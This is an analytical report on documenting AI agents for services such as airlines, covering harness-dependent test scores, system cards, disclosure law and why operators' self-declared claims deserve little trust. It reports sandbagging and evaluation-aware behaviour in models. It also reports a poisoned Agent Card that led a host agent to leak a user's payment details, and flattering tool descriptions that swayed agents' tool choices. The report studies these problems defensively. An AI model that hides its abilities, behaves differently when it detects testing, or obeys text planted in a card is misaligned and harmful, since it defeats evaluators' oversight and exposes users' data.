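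Some of these gaps may be less reliable than they look. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) observes that comparisons often rest on single runs, so readers can't tell how much a score would vary if the same harness were run again. It also reports that one harness led a minimal one by 14 points over two runs with the same model, and cites a study in which one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the test and 73.4% with a full one. That difference is a good reason to distrust rankings of harnesses and an even better reason to distrust claimed limits on what a system can do, since a tester with the minimal connection could have signed a statement that the system solves about a fifth of the tasks.

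A higher score can mean that an agent solves the same tasks more often or that it solves new ones. *Elicitation or Expansion?* (Kim, Seo et al., 2026) separated the two by running each task many times. On a question about who produced the film *Blow Out*, the original harness repeated the question as its second search and never found the relevant page in 128 attempts. An improved harness searched instead for the name from the first search. The same small model then reached the page in 125 of 128 attempts and answered correctly in 122. It would therefore have been wrong to certify, after the first 128 failures, that the model couldn't answer this question.

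Such jumps were not typical. On the hard questions in that test, the improved harnesses raised the share that the model solved at least once in 128 attempts from 70.73% to at most 73.17%, while a larger model in the original harness reached 78.05%. A better harness does not seem to make a small model as capable as a large one, so a tester who has tried several harnesses and a generous budget has some evidence of a practical ceiling. Increasing the budget can also stop helping. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes joint tests in which one model hit its token limit on about 81% of the Cybench tasks that it failed, yet much larger simulated budgets barely improved its results.

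Results from Kim and colleagues' method also show that competence and harm call for different scores. On a test of predicting criminal charges, a small model in an improved harness beat a larger model in the original harness by 16.05 points when each had one attempt per task. With 64 attempts per task, the larger model scored 4 points higher. An airline deciding whether to trust a booking would look at the single-attempt scores. The 64-attempt scores would matter more if the task were breaking into the airline's server, because one success is enough.

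### When a fixed configuration restores the ceiling

One reply to the lower-bound argument is to certify the whole system instead of the model. Mahran notes that a tester can choose to test either one. A new tool is just another input to a bare model, and the old result doesn't show what will happen once it is added. If the tester evaluated the deployed system, adding a tool makes it a different system, so the old result no longer applies. Huyut recommends that banks validate the model together with its harness. In that study, one model ranked first of four for compliance in one harness and last in another.

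Such a credential could state that the travel assistant, with this model version, these instructions, these three tools and this budget, failed all 100 hacking exercises. It would lapse if any of those items changed, and the service would need attestation to confirm that the agent is running the certified configuration. This answers the objection that the operator could change the agent later. Whether it sets a real ceiling on the agent's capability depends on what the configuration leaves open.

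The list has to include everything that affects performance, even items that look harmless. In Huyut's bank, adding a long, innocuous customer history to the model's input raised the violation rate from 9.6% to 11.1%. The list also has to limit the number of attempts. If an agent fails all 100 independent exercises of the same kind, the usual 95% confidence bound still allows a success rate of about 3% per attempt. At that rate, another 100 attempts would produce at least one success about 95% of the time. And since the user writes the requests, the testers must have tried the sort of requests a determined user would write.

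None of this rules out sandbagging, because a model with a fixed configuration can still have abilities that it hides. Mahran concludes that inferring from behaviour alone that a model lacks an ability requires assuming that the model cooperated.

The reply works best when the limit comes from how the system is built rather than from a run of failed tests. A text-only model with no transcription tool cannot watch a video, however the user phrases the request, unless someone adds such a tool. A travel assistant whose only tools are a flight search and a capped payment is nearly as easy to bound. An agent that can run code and browse the open web is much harder to bound, because it can download new software or call another company's model in the middle of a task without its operator changing anything on the certified list.

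## What the documentation should disclose

When an agent presents its identity record, a program usually reads it first. An airline's server, for example, has a few seconds to answer a request, so it can compare some fields with the airline's rules but cannot study a report. A person might read the full documentation later, perhaps after a complaint. The record therefore needs only the items that could affect whether the airline admits the agent, restricts it to some functions, asks a human to confirm a step, refuses the request, or contacts whoever runs the agent. Other items can stay in the full system card.

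### Items that could change a decision

The *exact model and version* determine which published test results apply. If the record has only a vague model name, the airline should treat the agent as untested.

A precise model name can also identify the safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two products share one underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology and is open to all users, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos. A record that gives the model only as "Claude 5.2" would hide this difference. A company that hosts software might let a Fable-based agent read its code but first ask the operator of a Mythos-based agent why the agent needs access.

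The *operator and its contact details* matter when something goes wrong. The Philadelphia police did not learn who had sent them a false tip until Anthropic told them 81 days later. A service with a working contact can suspend one agent and call its operator instead of blocking the operator's whole network. The contact has to reach someone who can stop the agent.

An agent's tools and memory affect how much data a service should release to it. Unlike an agent that can only search for flights, one that can send email could pass a passenger's details to a stranger. A hospital would want to know whether an agent keeps records after a session ends. Memory can also carry an attack from one site to the next. Chan and colleagues mention that stored memory might contain a *jailbreak*, text designed to make a model ignore its rules.

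An agent's *tested abilities* could determine whether the airline lets it buy a non-refundable ticket without asking the traveller to confirm. Each score should therefore come with the test's name, date and configuration. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a short claim can leave out. In its example, "GPT-5 achieves 0.994 on MATH", the figure is the accuracy on one part of a benchmark called MATH-500. "Books flights correctly 98% of the time" could likewise refer only to one-way trips.

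Published results rarely include the configuration. Reuel and colleagues built a database of about 102,000 results for 5,816 models. At least one basic setting for rerunning the test was missing in 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric. The missing setting was often the limit on output length or the *temperature*, which controls how randomly the model chooses words. For agent benchmarks, every result lacked the evaluation plan and the evaluation limits. The database draws on leaderboards, testing software and volunteers, so a setting that a developer mentions only in a PDF may count as missing. Still, where more than one organisation had reported the same metric for a model, the scores differed by more than 5% in 94 of 181 cases. An airline that reads a score without its configuration therefore has little idea what another tester would have found.

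*Known limits*, such as "cannot process video" in the telemedicine case, show when to bring in a human. The record should distinguish between limits that come from the system's design and tasks that the agent failed in a test, because an agent that fails a test may still be able to do the task.

*Resistance to prompt injection* affects which pages a service should show an agent. An airline might send fares without customer reviews to an agent that often obeys planted text. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes that model as "significantly more robust to prompt injections" than GPT-5.6 Sol. This comparison helps an operator choose between the two models, but to set its rule, an airline needs the attack success rate, the kind of attack and the number of attempts.

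*Safeguards* determine which checks the service has to add. If the operator already asks the user to approve every payment, the airline may not need to ask again. Practitioners interviewed for *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026) wanted each agent to have a card showing its level of autonomy and "evidence of least privilege", meaning evidence that the agent has only the access it needs.

*Incidents* could lead the airline to watch an agent more closely or to close one function until the operator fixes a fault. A count of incidents is hard to interpret without usage totals, since three wrong payments in a hundred bookings is a much higher failure rate than three in a million. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), which catalogues public reports of agent failures, warns that these reports lack such totals and so cannot support failure rates or rankings of vendors. An operator knows its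 own usage and can supply the total. The registry also separates harm that occurred from attacks that researchers only demonstrated.

The *expiry date* determines when the airline's software requests a new record, which helps with outdated links. One date may not suit every field. *AgentFacts* (Grogan, 2025), a proposed format for agent metadata, suggests refreshing performance figures every few minutes while letting compliance certificates remain valid for months.

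### What existing documents contain

The oldest of these documents is the *model card*, which Mitchell and colleagues proposed in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, a 2018 preprint published in 2019. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) describes model cards as short, readable documents that explain what a model is for and how to use it responsibly. They work well for a model with one fixed task, because describing such a model comes close to describing the product. Meta later argued for system cards, reasoning that risk arises where data, model and product interact.

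OpenAI and Anthropic now publish system cards for their frontier models, Microsoft publishes Transparency Notes, and Google relies mainly on model cards. Sidhpurwala and colleagues point out that these documents differ in their sections, measures and risk categories. Most are PDFs or web pages that software cannot easily process.

Anthropic's November 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 is a recent example. According to the outline in Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), it covers topics including biological threats, cybersecurity, safeguards, prompt injection in agentic systems, sandbox escapes, honesty and the model's welfare. Much of this would interest an airline, but such cards are very long. The June card for the two products' predecessors had 319 pages, according to the review *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. By comparison, Parecki and Smith recommend that a login server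 read no more than 5 kilobytes of an application's metadata.

Two proposals from 2025 are closer to what a program could use. AgentFacts has ten categories of metadata, of which only the agent's identity and its underlying model are mandatory. The *Hazard-Aware System Card*, from Sidhpurwala and colleagues, adds a running record of dangers and fixes to the usual system card. Their paper gives the example of a health chatbot that offers dangerous advice when users frame questions around celebrity wellness trends. The company labels the flaw ASH-2025-0142, tightens a filter, changes the chatbot's instructions, and publishes version 1.3 of the card, which lists the flaw by that number. A hospital could then admit the chatbot only if its card is version 1.3 or later.

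| Item | AgentFacts | Hazard-Aware System Card |
|---|---|---|
| Model and version | Yes, in a mandatory category | Yes |
| Operator and contact | No named field | Governance contacts |
| Tools | Yes | Agent architecture, optional |
| Memory | No named field | No named component |
| Tested abilities | Accuracy and safety results, with no fields for date or configuration | Evaluation results |
| Known limits | Yes | Intended use, scope and limitations |
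| Prompt injection | No named field | A numbered hazard, if someone has found one |
| Safeguards | Mainly permissions | Yes, with versions |
| Incidents | No named field | Fixed flaws and hazards |
| Expiry | Yes | Version history |

An operator could easily fill some of these gaps by putting injection results among the safety evaluations in AgentFacts or adding a custom field for incidents. A less obvious gap is that the "version" field in AgentFacts holds the version of the format, so a service that expects the agent's version there will misread it. With no central body to assign hazard numbers, each vendor would number its own hazards, and Sidhpurwala and colleagues concede that this could produce overlapping numbers and confusion.

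Both formats mainly serve companies that want to buy or deploy an agent. A buyer cares about response times and price, which hardly matter to an airline that the agent visits. The airline cares more about the agent's tools, its memory and whom to contact, and neither format has a named place for each of these.

Other projects cover some of these items. *Agent Cards*, a documentation standard that a 2025 workshop accepted, includes memory, tools and governance data. A separate format, also called *Agent Cards*, covers planning, error recovery and the models inside the agent. Both differ from the A2A Agent Card, so a field labelled only "agent card" could point to several kinds of document.

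Even a well-specified format helps only if operators follow it. API Evangelist's *The A2A Standard* (2026) found 65 organisations publishing an A2A Agent Card in August 2026, but a program following the specification could read only ten of the cards.

### Why a document about a model does not describe an agent

System cards are long, but a service could have a language model extract the relevant facts once for each model version and store the result. The larger problem is that the card describes the model, while the airline needs to know about the travel company's agent, including whether it keeps passport numbers, whether it asks before it pays, and which filter screens web page text before the agent reads it. The model's developer may not know these things.

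Several companies may contribute to a single agent. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes HubSpot's Breeze, which businesses use to create their own agents from templates. Breeze uses only OpenAI's models and selects among them automatically. By default, its agents need approval before they act, but an agent started by a trigger, such as a change in a database, can run without it. OpenAI could document the models and HubSpot could document the platform, but only the business knows which instructions and approval settings it chose. A complete record for a Breeze agent would need information from all three.

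The software around a model can also affect results in the developer's own tests. In a biology exercise for the Fable and Mythos 5.2 card, teams reported operational problems that Anthropic attributed to "specific product surfaces and tool use", not necessarily to the model, according to the card as quoted by Mowshowitz. A travel company uses a different product surface and different tools, so it will have different problems.

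Developers warn against generalizing too far from their results. A note added to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after publication states that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". A booking assistant is another setting, so the operator would have to test it separately.

Because system cards can be revised, a record should also identify the edition it relies on. Anthropic corrected its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 two days after release. The correction changed the setting for the model's best result on Vending-Bench, one of the card's benchmarks, from "max effort" to "high effort". An operator that had copied the first edition into its record would have given the right score with the wrong configuration.

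A long card can still lack a number its readers need. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines how often a model recognises that it is being tested. The 5.2 card reports that this recognition appeared to influence a choice the model made in 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit of Mythos 5.2. The figure for Opus 5.5 was 36%. But cheema argues that the card gives little information about how much, or in which direction, the behaviour changed. A service would need that estimate to judge how well the audit predicts what the model does on a real website.

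### How much developers disclose

Staufer and colleagues examined 30 widely used agents as of 31 December 2025: 12 chat products, 5 browser agents and 13 business platforms. For each agent, they looked for public information on 45 items, eight of which concerned safety and testing. They found no information for 135 of the 240 safety and testing entries (56%). The missing share was 66% for business platforms, 60% for browser agents and 44% for chat products.

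| Finding | Agents, of 30 |
|---|---|
| No internal safety results disclosed | 25 |
| No information on third-party testing | 23 |
| No documented practice of disclosing by default that the agent is an AI | 21 |
| No guardrails documented | 9 |
| Results on ability benchmarks published | 9 |
| Stable name and network addresses published, so that sites can verify the agent | 7 |
| System card for the agent itself | 4 |

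The four agents with their own system cards were ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use, although the paper's case study of ChatGPT Agent counts only two such agents. All four come from companies that also develop the underlying model. Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight safety entries. The researchers found no agent-specific safety tests or third-party testing for Perplexity's Comet, a browser agent that acts with very little supervision, even though security researchers had shown that malicious web pages could give it commands.

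These counts measure public documents, not what the companies know or do. Staufer and colleagues did not test the agents, and they read mainly English and Chinese sources. They gave every company four weeks to correct its entry, but only four companies sent substantive comments. The sample also favours large and popular products, which probably have more documentation than small ones, so the average visiting agent may be less well documented than those in the sample. The counts exclude anything published in 2026.

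*Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) cites the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which regularly scores what model developers disclose, as finding that average transparency has fallen. Developers were most secretive about training data and computing power, but an airline has little use for information about either.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation that includes test results. This duty began in August 2025, but developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market. Regulators can request the documentation, and companies that build on a model are entitled to enough information to understand its abilities and limits. Developers of the most powerful models must also report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. The Act requires developers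 to publish a summary of the training data, but not the test results, the information for companies or the incident reports. An airline that receives an agent's request is neither a regulator nor a company building on the model, so it has no right to see these unpublished documents.

The Act also requires that people be told when they are dealing with an AI system. Chan and colleagues observe that a person who knows this may still not know which system it is.

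California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to *frontier models*, which it defines as those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. When developers release a new one, they must publish a report with the release date, the supported languages and types of output, the intended uses, any general restrictions on use, and a way to contact them. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk. They can redact trade secrets and security details. Reports of critical safety incidents go to a state office instead of the public.

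Services can read the Californian reports, but they contain little of what an airline would want to know. The contact they list is for the model's developer, not the travel company. Developers must list the model's output types but not its input types, so a developer could comply without mentioning that its model cannot process video. Neither the EU's rules for general-purpose models nor SB 53 would normally require a travel company to document a booking assistant that it builds on someone else's model. Staufer and colleagues conclude that voluntary reporting seems insufficient and that structured requirements may be necessary.

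### Reasons to withhold

Companies have some good reasons not to publish everything. The first is that attackers read documentation too, and a list of the injection attacks that worked on an agent would show them how to hijack it. Sidhpurwala and colleagues argue that openness led people to find more flaws in open-source software and fix them faster, although early critics expected published code to help attackers. They would publish a system's design, its test methods and a general description of its hazards, but share test prompts and filter settings only with trusted parties.

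The comparison is imperfect because programmers can usually patch a software flaw, while agents may always be vulnerable to some injections, so a published weakness could stay useful to attackers for longer. This is a strong argument for keeping the successful prompts secret, but a weaker one for hiding the success rate. An attacker can estimate the rate by trying a few attacks, whereas an airline cannot test every agent that visits.

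The main privacy concern is the *system prompt*, the operator's standing instructions to the model. Chan and colleagues note that it can contain sensitive information about the user as well as facts that matter to a service, such as a jailbreak. The operator could publish the few rules that affect a service, such as "asks the user before paying", along with a hash of its general instructions so that the service can detect changes. The operator should leave each user's details out of the hashed text, since a hash unique to one person could be used for tracking. Operators can also show some claims only to some parties.

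Published tests also lose their value if developers can train on them. An assistant that has seen all 200 test bookings might pass every one and still fail on a new itinerary. The tester should keep the bookings private, although this makes the result harder for others to check. The documentation should still state the date, the temperature, the tools and the number of attempts, since disclosing these doesn't expose the bookings.

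Finally, companies want to protect trade secrets. Sidhpurwala and colleagues accept this for unusual, carefully assembled data sets but think the industry treats far too much as secret. Trade secrets are less of an obstacle to disclosure for access decisions, since a service does not need to know how a developer trained a model.

### A minimum record for one agent

The example record below uses invented names and figures. It describes the travel assistant after its move from model M-2 to M-3. It omits the traveller's spending limit because that is a permission, and permissions belong in the delegation token.

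```
ILLUSTRATION ONLY

id               travel-assistant:8c1f
issued           1 June
expires          1 July
operator         Example Travel
stop contact     duty desk, phone and email, 24 hours
model            M-3, release 2, from Example Models
instructions     version 14, sha256 51d0...a93c
tools            flight search, payment, calendar
                 cannot run code or send email
memory           deletes passenger data after each session
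inputs           text and images; no video or audio
safeguards       user approves every payment
booking test     wrong fare in 9 of 200 one-way bookings
                 28 May, this configuration, one attempt each
                 tester: Example Travel
injection test   obeyed text planted in reviews, 6 of 150 attempts
                 29 May, this configuration
                 tester: Example Travel
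not tested       group bookings, refunds
incidents        1 wrong payment in 40,000 bookings
                 January to May, on the previous model, M-2
full card        (web address), sha256 c77e...12b8
```

The record is less than 2 kilobytes, and an airline's software could act on it directly. The assistant chose the wrong fare in 4.5% of the test bookings, so the airline might sell it refundable tickets immediately but ask the traveller to confirm non-refundable ones. The record gives counts because a percentage alone would not show the size of the test. With 200 bookings, the true error rate could plausibly be between about 2% and 8%.

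Given the injection test result, the airline could leave customer reviews out of the fares it sends this assistant. It could also pass group bookings to its staff. It should give the incident figure little weight, because the bookings it covers ran on a different model. The "tester" lines show that the operator ran both tests, so a cautious airline might set stricter limits than it would if an independent laboratory had run them.

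The airline also needs a rule for blank fields. If it treated a missing injection test more leniently than 6 failures in 150, operators would do better by not testing. It could instead apply the same restrictions to a blank field as to the worst result it would accept, so that operators gain nothing by leaving out a poor result.

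## Why self-declared capability claims are weak evidence

Example Travel ran both tests in its assistant's record and wrote the rest of the record itself. Even if the company signs the record, an airline still has to decide whether to believe it.

### Four conditions for trusting an ID

Chan and colleagues give four conditions that must hold before a service can rely on an agent's ID. The ID must reach the service exactly as its author created it, the named author must be the real one, the ID must belong to the instance that presents it, and the service must trust the author. Three of these conditions have a matching attack. The last column of the table shows how an A2A Agent Card signed by its operator fares.

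| Condition | Attack | Signed Agent Card |
|---|---|---|
| The ID arrives unaltered | *Tampering*: someone changes the ID on its way to the service | Meets it, because any change makes the signature invalid |
| The named author created it | *ID spoofing*: someone writes an ID and claims it came from the author | Meets it, if the service knows which key belongs to the author |
| The ID belongs to this instance | *Instance spoofing*: someone uses the author's ID for their own agent | Does not meet it for a visiting agent |
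| The service trusts the author | None given | Does not address it |

Instance spoofing works because Agent Cards are normally public. A stranger could download Example Travel's signed card and have another agent present it to an airline. The signature would still be valid because the card is genuine. To prevent this, the visiting agent would have to prove something a copier cannot. It could, for example, sign each request with a private key whose public half appears in the card. An agent that offers a service is better protected because its card contains its own web address, so a copy would send customers to the genuine agent.

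Operators also have to sign their cards for any of this to apply. In *Your Agent Card is Naked*, Pico (2026) claimed in May that every Agent Card in production was unsigned. The post cites no survey, and it reports that Pico's own company, which sells trust services for agents, had just started signing its card. Still, signatures are optional in A2A, so a service can't count on finding one.

Chan and colleagues call an ID *verifiable* if it withstands the three attacks. They treat *accuracy* as a separate property and leave it out of their analysis, along with the question of whom to trust. Even a trusted author can make a mistake or link to the wrong document. A malicious operator can also sign its own false card and pass every signature check, as Prasetya points out in *A2A Agent Card Poisoning*. If Example Travel signs the statement "wrong fare in 9 of 200 bookings", the airline can be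 sure that Example Travel said so, but the real count could be 40.

### Why a false claim can pay

Honest mistakes aside, there is a general reason to discount what operators say about their own agents. The argument has four premises:

1. Someone acts on the claim. Travellers choose an agent, and airlines decide what it may do, partly on the basis of its record.
2. The operator prefers one answer, whatever the truth is. It wins work by overstating the agent's competence, and it gets past restrictions by understating what the agent could do to cause harm.
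3. The claim costs the same whether it is true or false. Typing "9 of 200" is no more effort than typing "40 of 200".
4. Nobody checks the claim before acting on it, and the operator suffers nothing later if it was false.

If all of this holds, operators of good and bad agents will make the same claim, so it barely helps the airline tell the agents apart. Economists call such claims "cheap talk".

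Even if only a few operators invent good results, the honest ones look worse by comparison and lose business, which gives them a reason to stop publishing their own bad results.

An operator can have reasons both to advertise a capability and to hide it. For example, the ability to write and run code attracts customers, but it might lead an airline to restrict the agent. An operator that wants both customers and unrestricted access would advertise the ability on its own website and omit it from the record it shows to airlines. A service could catch this by comparing the website with the record, but few services are likely to do so for every visitor.

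### Flattering descriptions win work

The clearest evidence that claims affect behaviour comes from experiments in which a language model chooses between tools. Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, gave models a task and two tools that did exactly the same thing. One had its original description and the other had an edited one. The experiment used 258 tasks from a public benchmark, each in both orders, because models favour whichever tool comes first. (With identical descriptions, GPT-4.1 used the first tool correctly in 80.2% of cases and the second in 13.6%.)

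Adding one sentence to a tool's description, which called the tool the most effective for its purpose and said to use it whenever possible, was enough to make models choose it over the original much more often. GPT-4.1 used the edited tool correctly in 78.3% of cases and the original in 10.5%. For Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model, the figures were 66.9% and 8.5%. Combining several edits gave the edited tool more than 11 times the usage of the original.

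Some of the edits added unsupported claims that a person might find relevant. GPT-4.1 used a tool about four times as often as an identical tool without the claim if the description called it "actively maintained", and about 1.4 times as often if it named Google as the developer. The Google claim did not affect Qwen2.5-7B's choices, so the effect depends on the model as well as the wording.

These models are old, and newer ones may be harder to sway. But *Spoofing the Toolbox* (October 2026) still treats misleading tool descriptions as a threat, including from attackers with no access to the agent they want to fool.

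A small demonstration suggests that the same thing happens with Agent Cards. In LevelBlue's *Agent In the Middle*, a security consultant set up four dummy agents and asked a host agent to convert pounds to dollars. One dummy was a currency converter, and another had a card that grossly exaggerated its abilities. The host wrote that the currency converter was the most appropriate agent, but then picked the one with the exaggerated card. The test used one question and one model, so it shows that this failure can happen but not how often it does.

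### The poisoned Agent Card

Several web pages from 2026 describe a worse problem, in which a false card makes the agent that reads it leak private data. One of them, theorydelta's *A2A Agent Card Skill Descriptions Are an Unprotected Injection Surface* (2026), reports that the security company Keysight achieved a 100% success rate in tested scenarios.

The original is Keysight's *Agent Card Poisoning* (12 March 2026), which contains no such figure. It describes one simulated hotel booking. A host agent had collected other agents' cards, one of which contained hostile text. When a user asked for a room, the host sent the user's name, travel details and payment card information to an outside address, then passed on the booking as it should have. Keysight gives neither a number of trials nor a success rate. The company has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells a network-testing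 product that includes a simulation of this attack.

The result is still credible because the attack is a form of prompt injection, which is well documented. The conference talk *One Agent to Rule Them All* warns of the same weakness. Nobody has established how often the attack would work against a real system. theorydelta concedes that a host may be much less vulnerable if it reduces each card to a structured summary before passing it to its model.

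The victim here was an agent choosing a supplier, but a service that reads visitors' records could make the same mistake. If an airline asked a language model to decide whether to admit each agent based on the free text in its record, a hostile operator could write text intended to sway the model. An airline can avoid this by using ordinary software to read only a few fixed fields. Requiring a valid signature would not prevent the attack, because the operator would sign the hostile text.

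### Descriptions that do not match the software

The best data on how often self-written descriptions are wrong come from MCP servers, which offer tools to agents. This is the reverse of an agent visiting a service, but in both cases whoever runs the software writes its description, and the protocol doesn't require anyone to check it.

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, collected 19,200 tools from 2,214 servers and used a language model to compare each tool's description with its code. They asked the model once whether the two matched and once whether they conflicted, with a further step to settle disagreements between the answers. They found mismatches in 1,907 of the 17,030 tools that had both a usable description and code. Those 1,907 tools were 9.93% of all the tools collected, and 35% of the servers had at least one.

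Overclaiming was the most common kind of mismatch, at 35.4% of cases. One tool was described as asking the user for approval before placing an order on a financial exchange, but its code placed the order directly. In about a quarter of cases, the tool's main function broadly matched its description, but the tool also had an undisclosed side effect. For example, a PDF converter described as working locally uploaded each file to an outside company.

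On 400 real, human-labelled examples, the automated checker caught 192 of 197 mismatches and wrongly flagged about 8 of the 203 sound descriptions. If it erred at the same rates across the whole collection, the true share of checked tools with mismatches would be closer to 8% than 11%.

Much of this is probably carelessness, though Shi and colleagues don't establish intent. Programmers change the code and forget to update the description, or describe a feature they plan to add. About 8% of servers account for 60% of the mismatches. *From Docs to Descriptions* (2026) looked at 10,831 MCP servers and found that 3,449 of them gave wrong meanings for the inputs their tools expect, which it attributes to a habit of writing the code first and the description last. Someone trying to deceive users would have little reason to describe inputs wrongly, since that only makes the tool harder to use.

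For an airline, why capability claims are wrong matters less than how often they are wrong, because a careless operator's record is as misleading as a dishonest one's. The cause does affect the remedy, since penalties deter liars but have less effect on people who don't know that their documentation is out of date.

### Models sold under another name

Money might distort claims in the market for resold model access. Resellers buy access to models and sell it on, often to customers in countries that the developer doesn't serve. The customer pays for a named model but can't see which one answers. Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in *KBF* that a reseller can cut its costs by quietly using a cheaper model for some or all requests. The 16 model services they used to develop their test charged from $0.05 to $5.00 per million input tokens, so the incentive can be large.

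In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found 17 unofficial resellers of AI models whose services appeared in 187 academic papers. They tested eight models from each of three popular resellers, using a method that identifies a model from its answers. Of the 24 combinations, 11 failed the identity check, and another three gave answers unusually far from the official model's. In two cases, a model sold as GPT-5 looked more like GLM-4-9B, a small model that anyone can download for free.

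Cost-cutting doesn't explain all of these results, because in four of the 11 failures the answers matched a larger or newer model than the one on sale, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini. The identity check also wrongly flagged 3% of honest services in a trial with known models, a rate that would produce about one false alarm among 24 services. Zhang and colleagues therefore describe the failures as consistent with substitution and make no claim about the sellers' intent.

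Even a true statement of which model an agent uses can mislead a service about how well the agent will perform. Gemini-2.5-flash passed the identity check at all three resellers, but its accuracy on a set of medical exam questions was about 37% through each of them, compared with 83.82% through Google's official service. The cause is unknown.

Fang and colleagues found problems at a lower rate. They tested 28 services on six platforms, and seven were inconsistent with the official model. Neither team drew a random sample, so the two rates don't show how common substitution is across the market.

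An operator can also pass on a false claim in good faith. If Example Travel bought access to M-3 from a reseller that supplied a cheaper model instead, it would unknowingly sign a record that falsely lists M-3.

### Asking the model

An airline could ask an agent what it is instead of relying on the operator's paperwork. In *CAPTA*, Yan, Huang and Duan (2026) asked 25 models "What model are you?" ten times each. Only 8% of the 250 answers named the exact model. Another 56.4% were correct but incomplete, giving only the company, family or generation, and 35.6% were wrong. Consistent answers were not necessarily correct. Claude Sonnet 5 called itself GPT-5 all ten times, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash called itself gpt-4o-mini all ten times.

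*I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (Li, Zhuang et al., 2024) found that seven of 27 models misstated their identity. Those models' outputs differed too much for one to be a copy of another, so the paper attributes the errors to hallucination. A model gets its name only from its training or its instructions, and training text contains many other models' names.

Models have identified themselves more accurately in some tests. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) reports that four reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, named their model family correctly in 314 of 320 trials, but none gave its exact model name.

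Models misidentify themselves more often when asked indirectly. Krishna and Jain (2026), in *STEMMA*, hid the question inside stories, puzzles and pictures when testing 16 models. The share of conversations in which a model flatly claimed a false identity ranged from 0% to 82%. Newer versions did much better than older ones from the same company. For example, one Qwen model gave a false identity in 74% of conversations and its successor in 14%. Developers can evidently train a model to give its name reliably, but an operator can also instruct a model to use any name, in which case its answer is again just the operator's claim.

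Asking an agent how it behaves works no better. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) measured how often models did things such as abandoning a correct answer under pressure or breaking a company's policy, and asked the same models to predict those rates. Across 12 model set-ups and nine tests, the average correlation between predicted and actual rates was 0.04, where 1 means the predictions track behaviour perfectly and 0 means they don't track it at all.

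When the models could see the exact test questions, the figure rose to 0.24. But asking the same models about "capable AI agents in general" gave 0.28, which suggests they were drawing on general knowledge of AI and had no special insight into themselves. They were also biased in their own favour, predicting rates of harmful behaviour about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for a generic agent. An operator that fills in its record by asking the model will therefore tend to understate the risks without meaning to.

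### What could keep operators honest

According to several replies to the incentive argument, operators are tempted to lie but risk a penalty if they do. To compare these replies, suppose an operator gains *g* from a false claim, gets caught with probability *p*, and loses *L* if caught. Lying is profitable on average only if *g* is greater than *p* × *L*. If a false test result is worth 2,000 euros and getting caught costs 50,000, lying loses money on average when checks catch more than 4% of false claims.

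*Legal liability* raises *L*. A company that signs a false statement to get access could face a claim for damages, and the signature makes it hard to deny having made the statement. This should work reasonably well on an established travel company but works badly on an operator that nobody can find. Of the 17 resellers that Zhang and colleagues identified, 15 were run by individuals who did not clearly disclose their identities, and only one had a valid corporate registration. Vague claims are also hard to punish. "Books flights reliably" is open to many interpretations, while "wrong fare in 9 of 200 one-way bookings on 28 May" is either true or false.

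*Reputation* also raises *L* if the operator expects to stay in business and can't easily change its name, for example by registering a new web address. Four of the 17 resellers had shut down by the time the study appeared. Services would also have to share what they learn about operators with one another.

*Spot checks* raise *p*, and some are cheap. Once they had built a reference profile, Fang and colleagues could check for about $0.67 whether a service was really running GPT-6 Astra. Example Travel could afford to run this check on its supplier every week. An airline can't do this as easily, because it sees only the agent's requests and can't freely query the model behind them.

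A seller can try to evade such checks by recognising the test questions and sending them to the genuine model, or by swapping only a small share of requests. In simulations, Fang and colleagues caught 95% of sellers that swapped 15% of requests, but *API-TAIL* (2026) observes that low rates of substitution are both profitable and hard to detect. It also warns that honest providers choose their own settings and hidden instructions, usually without documenting them, and that a crude test can mistake those choices for a different model. A service that punishes operators based on a spot check therefore needs a low rate of false alarms.

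Spot checks help least with understated abilities, because a failed test doesn't rule an ability out.

### Silence as bad news

Economists have a more optimistic argument, called *unravelling*, that operators will disclose their results without being ordered to. Suppose ten agents visit an airline, and they obey planted text in 1%, 2%, 3% and so on up to 10% of attempts. Each operator knows its own agent's figure and can prove it at no cost. If all ten operators stay silent, the airline assumes each agent is average, at 5.5%, so the five operators with lower figures gain by revealing them. The remaining agents average 8%, so the operators at 6% and 7% reveal theirs too. This continues until only the operator of the worst agent is silent, and the airline can treat silence as the worst possible result.

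The argument works only if operators have to prove their claims. If they can write whatever they like, the operator at 10% will write "1%" and the process will never start. The argument therefore gives operators of good agents a reason to pay for evidence that others can check, but it doesn't make an unsupported claim more believable.

It also assumes that operators are silent because they have something to hide, but silence is too common among MCP servers for that to explain it. Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, drew 400 servers at random from a list of 24,135 and found that 58.8% of their tools left out the optional safety annotations, which developers can use to warn that a tool changes or deletes data. In a hand-picked sample of servers, the figure was 41.5%. Many developers probably never thought about the annotations. Similarly, a missing test result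 may mean only that the operator never ran the test.

Treating a blank field as a bad result would encourage operators to run the missing test, but if nobody can check the results they report, it would also encourage them to make one up.

### When the operator's word is enough

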